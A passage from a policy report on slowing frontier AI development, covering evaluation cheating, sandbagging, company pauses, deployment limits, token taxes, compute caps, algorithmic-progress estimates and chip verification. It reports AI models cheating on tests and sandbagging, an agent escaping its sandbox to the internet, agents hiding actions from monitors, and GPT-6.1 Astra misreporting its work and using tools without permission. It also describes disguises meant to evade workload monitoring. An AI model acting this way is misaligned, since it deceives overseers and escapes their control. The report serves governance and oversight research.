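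METR had a different problem measuring GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the result depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring. Counting the cheating attempts as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

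Neither way of counting cheating is obviously right, because a model that cheats may be unable to do the task honestly or may have found a quicker way to a high score. This ambiguity makes it harder to tell whether a model is under a capability ceiling. But the cheating is useful evidence for a risk assessment, because a model that violates the intent of a test may also violate the intent of its instructions in real use.

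### Models that underperform on purpose

If a test score decides whether a company may continue, the company has a reason to want a low score. It could, for example, train its model to do badly on tests of AI research, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might also underperform without the company intending it, if the model recognised that it was being tested. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising evaluations.

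The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could probably detect sandbagging by companies. Inspectors could briefly train a copy of the model on the tasks they suspect it was made to fail. If the model already had the ability, its performance should improve much faster than if it were learning the skill from nothing. AI auditors could also read the company's research records for signs that the company had trained the model to fail.

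Both methods are promising but have gaps. Extra training can uncover only the abilities that testers think to look for, and searching the records works only if they are complete. A government could also hide a stronger model from inspectors, and no test of the declared model would reveal it.

### What companies did at their own thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have set their own thresholds, and their experience suggests how such rules work under competition. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers may use the model's full cyber abilities.

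Crossing the threshold therefore restricted who could use an ability, but not whether OpenAI could possess it or develop stronger models. The company did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models later in September, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". By mid-November, Willison was comparing reviews of the successor model, Astra 6.2.

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

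On 30 November, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while smaller research projects continued. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model is allowed to help with research on more capable models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The wait is much shorter than the nine months the AI Futures Project suggests, and Anthropic describes it as experimental.

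An international agreement would weaken the competitive pressure behind Anthropic's change of policy, because rivals would face the same limits. But a government might still be tempted to reinterpret a threshold once its own leading company had reached it. Negotiators would have to settle in advance whether a developer that crosses a threshold must stop training, delete the model, or only withhold some of its abilities from the public.

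## Restricting deployment

A government could restrict what developers do with finished models without restricting training. Deploying a model involves separate decisions about whether to release it to the public, whether the developer's own staff may use it, and how much output to sell. The developer also decides whether the model may act through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, or only answer questions.

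Companies already make these decisions separately. In November 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic sells it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. OpenAI restricts functions within a single model. The public GPT-6 Astra reviews code for security flaws but refuses to write exploits, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*.

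### Which harms depend on deployment

Job losses from AI depend on how much employers use it. A model used only inside the laboratory that developed it displaces few people elsewhere, so a limit on the volume of use directly targets the cause of job losses.

Misuse depends more on who has access than on how many people do, because a single user might cause a disaster. Calero argues that most of the harm from catastrophic misuse comes from more capable models, not wider use. Withholding a dangerous model from the public would prevent most outside misuse, unless somebody stole the weights.

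Loss of control can begin before a developer releases a model. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Limits on internal use and on tools, or better security, might have prevented this, but a ban on public release would not have. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could restrict the flow of information between AIs working in-house and give a named person the power to withdraw an internal model that looks too risky.

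The appendixes to Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* propose separate rules for training and deploying AI systems. The rules depend on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer could train a system strong in only one of these without permission, but might need an approved safety case in every country where people use it. For a system strong in two, the developer would have to register the training, then pass independent audits before deployment. A system strong in all three would need an approved safety plan before training and, before deployment, a kill switch that nobody can remove.

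These rules would give companies a reason to sell AI that advises people instead of acting for them. But a system also counts as autonomous if somebody could easily make it act without much supervision, so a company could not move a model into a lower tier by removing tools that customers could easily add back.

### Responding to harm that people can observe

The best argument for deployment limits is that governments can respond to harm they have observed. They can wait until unemployment rises in occupations that have adopted AI, then adjust the limit as more evidence arrives, whereas setting a training cap requires them to guess how much compute would produce a dangerous model. Calero thinks political support for measures such as unemployment compensation or a universal basic income may be strongest just as displacement begins. Slower adoption would lengthen that period.

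Governments can also quickly reverse a deployment limit that proves too strict, because customers can start using the models almost as soon as the limit ends. After a training cap ended, developers would still need months to train the models it had prohibited.

A release is much harder to reverse than a restriction. Aguirre warns in *How to not build AGI* that rolling back a system is very hard once people are using it, especially if others have reached the same capability. Even an unreleased system creates pressure to use it and a temptation to leak or steal it. Deployment limits therefore suit harms that grow gradually, such as unemployment, much better than a catastrophe that nobody could undo.

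### A tax that rises with capability

A token tax is a charge on each token a model processes or produces. Calero rejects a flat rate because it would treat AI that helps people do their jobs the same as AI that replaces them. He assumes more powerful systems are more likely to replace workers, so he proposes a rate that rises with a model's capability, with little or no tax on weaker models.

A flat tax could make the most capable models more attractive relative to weaker ones. Suppose governments charged $5 per million output tokens and companies passed the full tax on to customers. At the November prices that TecAdmin lists, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen would rise 67%, from $7.50 to $12.50, while GPT-6.2 Astra would rise 12.5%, from $40 to $45. Charging $20 for Astra and nothing for Hydrogen would instead make the stronger model 50% more expensive and leave the weaker one's price unchanged.

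Calero's assumption may be wrong, because automation can create tasks as well as remove them. He would therefore accept a flat tax if the evidence showed that job losses followed heavy use of AI in general, and no tax if it showed no such losses. The distinction between helping and replacing workers is also less clear than it sounds because, as he notes, AI could make a few people so productive that they displace everyone else in their field.

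The tax also needs a measure of capability, and Calero concedes that computing operations per query are an imperfect one. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Sol approaches Astra on some programming tests at about a fifth of the cost per task, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). A tax based on price or compute would treat Sol as a minor model, while a tax based on those tests would treat it almost like Astra. OpenAI also says both models need fewer tokens to finish demanding work. If that trend continues, a fixed tax per token will raise less and less revenue for the same job.

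The tax would raise revenue when income from wage taxes might be falling, and this revenue could help governments pay for the adjustment. The tax would also slow AI development somewhat, since companies that sell less have less to invest in research. Calero considers this effect too indirect to rely on against catastrophic risks.

### A speed limit on running AI

Aguirre would limit how fast an AI system may run, as well as how much compute goes into it. *Keep the Future Human* warns that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people and join into groups larger and more effective than any human organisation. His starting limit is 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A developer can use that allowance to run one copy of a model very fast or many copies more slowly, so the limit restrains both the speed of a system and the size of a group.

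Keep the Future Human defines the rate as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. The compute includes every computation that could have changed the output. Compute from separate conversations with unrelated customers would therefore presumably not be added together, but compute from copies working together on a problem would be. The rule thus limits how powerful a single system can become, and it might hardly affect a company's total sales.

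The limit is generous. It equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. If a model needs 10¹² FLOP to produce each token, the permitted output is

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹² = 10⁸ tokens per second,

enough for a million copies writing 100 tokens per second each. A million tireless researchers could probably speed up AI development a great deal. Aguirre accepts that his limits might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems. He intends them as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and would manage less extreme systems through liability and licensing.

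He also limits the total compute used to produce any output, including the model's training, to 10²⁷ FLOP. A system running at the speed limit would use that much in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. If its training had already used half the allowance, it would have 58 days. When AI systems work from each other's outputs, the count includes all the compute in the chain since the last significant change made by a person. Together, the two limits would restrict how long a very large AI system could keep building on its own work without human involvement.

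Chips could enforce such limits by metering inference. Each licence would cover a set amount of computation, and regulators could turn a model off by refusing to renew the licence.

### Why some proposals encourage deployment

Several advocates of a slowdown would restrict deployment very little or even encourage it. MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use, and the AI Futures Project's inference floor would shift compute from research to serving customers.

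A ban on releasing models might speed up AI research for some months and slow it down later. If Anthropic had been unable to sell its models in 2025 and had moved all its inference compute to research, its R&D compute would have grown by about two thirds, based on Epoch AI's estimates of its budget. The company could not have kept this up for long unless investors or a government replaced the lost revenue. A government worried about an imminent intelligence explosion would care most about the first months.

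A ban would also widen the gap between what developers have and what the public has seen. If a laboratory finished a better model every two months, a one-year ban would leave its staff six models ahead of everyone else. The public would encounter all the new capabilities at once when the ban ended. Calero values the spread of less capable AI partly because it shows how well institutions and culture cope. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would probably have the opposite effect on the gap, creating what the group calls a "negative internal-public gap".

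Release also has drawbacks that its advocates tend to understate. Rivals can train on a released model's outputs, criminals can use it in attacks, and revenue from customers pays for the next generation of models. The case for encouraging deployment is strong for models that are fairly safe to use, but weak for one that could help somebody build a biological weapon.

### What OpenAI stopped in September 2026

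OpenAI made two different decisions that month, and they show how little a limit on release has to do with a limit on development.

The first was an internal pause after the research model reached the internet. It covered training, evaluation and any inference with tools for OpenAI's most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Public releases continued during the pause. On 29 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a tool-using model slightly weaker than the paused ones, and advertised its "near-Astra intelligence" for coding and computer use.

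The second decision was to cancel the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI confirmed on 28 September. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian report based on The Wall Street Journal, the model handled complex tasks without human help better than its predecessors. But it did not always report truthfully what it had done, and it sometimes carried on without permission and used outside tools when this might be dangerous. The report adds that OpenAI planned to build future GPT-6 models from the same base model. OpenAI also said the training pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the same report.

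The cancellation protected customers from a model that misled them, but it did not require OpenAI to stop using or improving the model. The faults that made the model unfit for sale would also be dangerous inside the company, where it might have access to code, research data and other AI systems. A rule that restricted only release would not address that danger.

Both restrictions were short. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, the company had blocked internet access during frontier training and used teams of AI agents to test its defences. Some of those agents escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet.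 OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws they used and found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. The two outside evaluators had found this flaw in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

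On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with extra filters for cybersecurity requests. OpenAI reported that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Agents' Last Exam test. The new model may well use the base model that OpenAI kept. Withholding one version delayed public access to better capabilities by a few weeks, and there is little sign that it slowed the research behind them.

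### When governments would have to limit inference

A slowdown that begins early enough can leave inference mostly unrestricted. Scher and colleagues want governments to stop training before anyone builds a dangerous model, partly because controlling inference would be more invasive. They identify two situations where governments would still need to control inference.

A slowdown might have to restrict deployment as well as training, for two reasons. First, a trained model could cause catastrophic harm just by running. Stopping new training would then come too late, and governments would have to secure every copy and decide who may use the model and for what. Second, a model could automate much of AI development and find algorithms that compensate for the limits on hardware.

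Either situation would undermine a simple way of enforcing the MIRI agreement, in which inspectors check whether chips are training new models or running existing ones, and treat running them (inference) as safe. Once models can do AI research, inspectors would also have to know what the models are working on. A company's internal use would need stricter limits than ordinary sales to customers, although customers could do AI research too.

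If governments delay the slowdown until models can do most AI research, the limits on deployment will also have to cover models that companies already depend on.

### Models that anyone can download

Governments can ban further releases of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, but they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. They cannot rely on built-in safeguards either. Aguirre would not exempt open-weight models from safety rules, and would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

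Open-weight models also limit how high a deployment tax can go, as Calero acknowledges. Suppose a company pays $40 for a task on a closed model and could do it for $10 on an open one, but considers the closed model's better result worth an extra $35. It will pay a tax of up to $5 (10 + 35 − 40 = 5) and switch to the open model if the tax is higher. If the open model improves until the difference in quality is worth only $30, any tax will make the company switch.

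Taxing cloud companies that host open-weight models would close part of this gap, but firms with their own chips could still avoid the tax. A tax can work on the most capable systems as long as open-weight models lag behind them. All eight November models that TecAdmin lists are closed, so their developers control access and could collect the tax. But Calero thinks taxes will no longer be well suited to preventing displacement once open-weight models are good enough to replace workers.

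## How much capabilities would rise under a compute cap

Open-weight models keep improving partly because developers find ways to get better performance from the same compute. Developers would continue to do this under a compute cap, so Miotti would lower the cap over time, and MIRI would also ban the research that produces these gains. How long a fixed cap can limit capabilities depends on how quickly the gains accumulate.

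### Compounding under a fixed limit

Suppose a cap holds training compute at C, and methods become g times as efficient each year. After t years, the largest legal training run has an effective compute of

C × g^t.

MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a twentieth of the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. If better methods multiply what a given amount of compute can achieve by g each year, they make up a factor of 20 in ln 20 / ln g years, which is about 2.7 years if g is 3 and 1.7 years if g is 6. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so if methods improved threefold a year from that point, a developer at the cap could have matched it by about the end of 2025. An agreement signed later would start from better methods, and after 2.7 years of threefold gains, a training run at the cap would achieve what a run 20 times larger could have achieved on the day of signing.

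MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents would have to shrink at the same rate, to 16 / g^t after t years, where g is the yearly gain. If g is six, the limit would fall below three after one year and below one after two.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The threefold rate usually comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho. It starts from a scaling law, which predicts how badly a model will predict text from its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D:

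L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

L is the model's error, E is the part that scaling cannot remove, and the other letters are constants. The paper treats later models as if they had more parameters and data than they did, then finds the yearly increase that best fits models from 2012 to 2023. This assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date, which is false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho concedes that correcting the assumption might make the estimated growth up to nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% interval for growth runs from 1.5 to 64 times per year.

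Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. They assume that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in compute but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 per year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6. The choice of Llama generation makes a large difference: the first two give factors of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1 to 50.

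The same data suggest that if training compute stopped growing, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units per year, compared with 0.55 at the frontier. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which was 1.05 units, would then take 3.5 years instead of 1.9. But the fixed-compute rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and developers achieved it while their research budgets were growing quickly.

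MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. It measures how fast the least compute any model had used to reach each level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels was a factor of 16 per year, and the weighted average was 60. The forecast for the following year is a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

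Catching up is easier than advancing because a developer can copy known methods and train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities while using 3% of its training compute. But distillation does not by itself take a developer past the best existing model. Under MIRI's draft, models from before the agreement would remain available for distillation. Models trained under the cap might therefore improve very quickly at first, then more slowly as they approached the level of the best earlier models.

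Controlled experiments give a much lower rate. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) trained small models with combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both together made it about 15 times as efficient over the six years, or 1.57 times per year. The experiments leave out synthetic data, reinforcement learning and any benefit that appears only in larger models, so they probably understate progress at the frontier.

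The table shows how long a cap would last at each rate.

| Yearly gain | Basis | Time for a capped run to gain a factor of 20 | Time until a 16-chip limit falls to one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Small controlled experiments | 6.6 years | 6.1 years |
| 3 | Scaling-law estimate from 2024 | 2.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 | Benchmark estimate from 2025 | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 16 | Catch-up progress, median | 1.1 years | 1 year |
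| 60 | Catch-up progress, weighted | 9 months | 8 months |

Ho's own guess, which includes post-training, is a factor of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but he doubts that any single number deserves much confidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that three well-known estimates of roughly threefold per year measure different things, including training efficiency and the cost of running a model, so their agreement can mislead.

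### Gains that need larger models

The calculations above apply the same yearly gain to training runs of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed innovations from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the innovations improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. Together, all the tested improvements raised efficiency by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

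They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, they estimate that the switch to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large runs, cut it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gains they could account for. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole decade may have brought only a 20-fold gain.

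Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from using existing ideas in ever larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. These models appear to gain 63% in efficiency per year over an LSTM as training runs grow, but they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. If a cap stopped training runs from growing, the 63% yearly gain would fall to zero, even if researchers worked as hard as before.

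Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulatory limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Limits could also make new ideas harder to find, because an idea that works well in a large model may look unimpressive in a small test.

Whether a cap has this second effect depends on how governments write it. If it limits only the size of each run, developers can still test an idea at the largest scale at which they could legally use it. The illustrative cluster of 50,000 H100s described earlier could perform about 470 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Its owner would miss only the ideas that start to work above the cap, and those would be useless until the cap rose. Under a limit on total R&D compute, developers would miss more ideas because they could no longer run many large tests. MIRI's rule that runs above 10²² FLOP may use only approved methods would have a similar effect.

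The evidence for scale dependence comes from experiments on small models. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. The study also omits reinforcement learning and reasoning models, and relies on other work for its figures on better data. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose for about a year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale dependence.

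Volunteers have also made rapid progress on fixed hardware. In the NanoGPT speedrun, they compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026) reports that the record fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026. Many early improvements used known techniques. But after January 2025, when most contributions were original, training time still fell by 57%, equivalent to roughly doubling the speed each year. One leading contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Muon, an optimiser invented for the contest, is now widely used.

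Two minutes on eight H100s comes to at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the level at which MIRI would require approval, so a compute cap would not restrict work like this. However, the contest measures time rather than FLOP, and many of its tricks may not help larger models.

### What happens when compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute and work out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

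Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is the efficiency of the methods, C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. F converts effective compute into a time horizon. In the second equation, λ measures how much research speeds up as experimental compute increases, and β measures how much harder further improvements become as methods get better.

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If we also assume that training and experimental compute grow together, these trends imply that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon.

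Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, each of which contains models trained with similar methods but different amounts of compute. If the theory is right, plotting the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of compute should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the families, and 94.9% after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had balanced model size and data. The slope was about 0.45, which means that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The gains seemed to level off somewhat in the largest models. Most time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the direct measurements for Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones.

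One forecast is based on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under that slowdown, models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. Completing them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the gains from compute level off, the delay for completing week-long tasks half the time rises from two years to seven. The forecast dates are probably too late, since the baseline assumes that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every seven months, while Ho and colleagues' frontier trend corresponds to doubling about every five.

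The equations behind this forecast of a commercial slowdown can also describe a cap. If governments limit only individual training runs, C stops growing while E keeps growing. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β in one of their appendices. With that value, the time horizon would grow at 0.95 / 1.95, or about half, of its former rate. This is close to the share of progress that remains at fixed compute in Ho and colleagues' data.

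If governments also stop experimental compute from growing, progress keeps slowing down. Solving the second equation with E held constant gives

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + β × r × t)^(1/β),

where r is the initial growth rate. Suppose methods were improving threefold per year when the limits began, so r is ln 3, and take β = 1 as an illustration. Efficiency would then rise about 4-fold in three years instead of 27-fold, and a 20-fold gain would take 17 years instead of 2.7. With β = 0.5, it would take about six years. On these assumptions, whether a cap covers experiments matters as much as whether the initial rate is threefold or sixfold.

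The Llama and Qwen test supports only the first equation, which connects effective compute to the time horizon. It does not test the model's assumption that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues call that assumption contestable and note that it rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. When they add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But this version still assumes that researchers can only partly replace experiments, and it does not include AI systems that do research.

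### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A developer short of compute could design experiments more carefully or choose ideas better. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They based the estimate on how much compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per employee between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. An elasticity above 1 means that more research labour can largely make up for missing compute, while a value near zero means that extra labour achieves almost nothing without more experiments.

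Whitfill and Wu's two versions of the model give very different elasticities. If research depends on the total amount of compute, the estimate is 2.58. If it depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, the estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They have only 27 yearly observations, and they assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 suggest that experiments and other research used about nine times as much compute as the final training runs. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over time.

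A cap on individual runs would weaken the bottleneck in the second version. That bottleneck arises because the largest models keep growing, so each realistic experiment needs more compute. With the largest legal run fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP, a company that doubled its research compute could run twice as many full-size experiments. A cap on total R&D compute would prevent this. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, the R&D cap would slow progress a great deal, even with millions of AI researchers. If it is a good substitute, those researchers could make up for much of the missing compute. The AI Futures Project assumes something in between when it estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would make progress about six times slower.

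AI can also run short of human help. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the most that AI can add while people still have to do some research tasks. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research capacity cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

however much effective compute is available. L is the amount of human research labour, and σ, which is below 1, measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for too little work on others. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, it can multiply research capacity by at most 100. With σ close to zero, the maximum is 10. The limit disappears once AI can do everything, and a shortage of experiments might then become the main obstacle. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly treats human labour, experimental compute, inference compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks.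 Data could be another, although Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) expects it to slow an acceleration without preventing one.

METR tested how much AI agents could contribute on their own to the NanoGPT speedrun. It gave each agent up to $10,000 for computing and model use over five days. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved training speed by only about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that people need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the setup encouraged the agents to run too many. The result provides little evidence about newer models or people working together with AI, but it suggests that in mid-2026 extra AI labour could not yet replace good research ideas.

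### More compute for each answer

Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model reason for longer. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the step to early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. A reasoning model trained at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore perform on such tests like a non-reasoning model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. That gain equals about two years of algorithmic progress at a threefold rate per year, but developers have already made this step and cannot repeat it under a future agreement.

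Models could keep improving by reasoning for longer, although each similar improvement tends to require several times as many tokens. A training cap does not restrict this. If a model needs 10¹¹ FLOP per token, an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses 10¹⁶ FLOP, one hundred-millionth of MIRI's cap. The number of available chips would limit how many such answers models could generate, so people could use longer reasoning more if governments let the stock of chips grow. Of the proposals discussed so far, Aguirre's limit on the total compute behind an output addresses longer reasoning most directly.

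Reinforcement learning, which teaches models to use longer reasoning well, is easier to restrict. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and improved them for 18 months through post-training alone. If this is right, a cap that covered only pretraining would have allowed all of that progress. MIRI's draft limits post-training as well.

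### Experiments that would narrow the range

Researchers could settle part of the dispute by repeating the controlled experiments on larger models. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% of peak speed, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $19,000, so a hundred runs would cost around $2 million. The experiments should include synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which the existing experiments leave out. If efficiency at this scale still improved threefold or more each year, a fixed cap would weaken quickly, and MIRI's case for restricting research would be stronger. If most of the gains came from moving to larger runs, a cap could stay effective much longer without a research ban.

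A company could test whether labour can replace experiments by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute, or the same compute but different amounts of help from AI, and comparing their progress. METR thinks comparing people with and without AI assistance would be very informative, though difficult to organise. Companies could also publish how they have divided their compute between experiments, reinforcement learning and final training runs. These figures would replace the weakest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's data.

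Once an agreement was in force, governments could measure for themselves how fast the cap was weakening as methods improved. Every six months, they could train a reference model with a fixed amount of compute and the best permitted methods, then test it against the previous one. Negotiators could agree in advance how far to lower the cap in response to the results.

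## What inspectors could verify

Governments can adjust a cap as methods improve, but adjusting it achieves little unless inspectors can tell whether developers comply. Some restrictions apply to objects such as chips and factories, which inspectors can count, seal or switch off. Others apply to the purpose of a computation, the subject of someone's research or the abilities of a model, which inspectors would have to infer from records, interviews and tests.

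The United States and China have not agreed on a way to verify any of this. In mid-November, even their channel for reporting AI incidents was not yet operational (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). The two presidents later agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but neither side explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Research is further along, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes three complementary kinds of verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, but notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

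### Counting and identifying the chips

Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster above the 16-chip limit into declared sites and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and number of chips, their network connections and, where available, their serial numbers. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

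Inspectors would first count the chips at a site, then check them against the register of declared chips. Seals and cameras would help inspectors confirm that nobody had swapped chips between visits. Inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to its data centre.

Most of this is possible now. Barnett and colleagues gave periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres their highest grade for readiness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also calls physical inspection deployable, but says it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous coverage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspections as relatively established and audits of cloud companies' capacity as novel. It suggests that enforcing export controls could test methods for a later AI agreement.

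Nuclear inspectors already work at this scale. Scher and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. These are good precedents for checking where equipment is, but a camera pointed at a rack of chips does not show what the chips are computing.

### Telling training from inference

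Chips are easiest to verify when they are off. MIRI's draft would require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot check well enough. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this fallback sufficient to control declared sites, because an operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from a single point. However, they assess only technical feasibility, and weak verification would make an agreement expensive because more chips would have to stand idle.

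If the chips keep running, inspectors need a signal that distinguishes training from inference. In both, the model processes data from input to output. In training, the chips also work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, then update the parameters. The speed of the update is limited mainly by memory speed, so power use drops briefly and leaves a recognisable pattern.

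Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured this pattern with a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training in four ways. A classifier that had not been trained on the disguise it was tested on still detected three of them at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, but adding a test for the parameter update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

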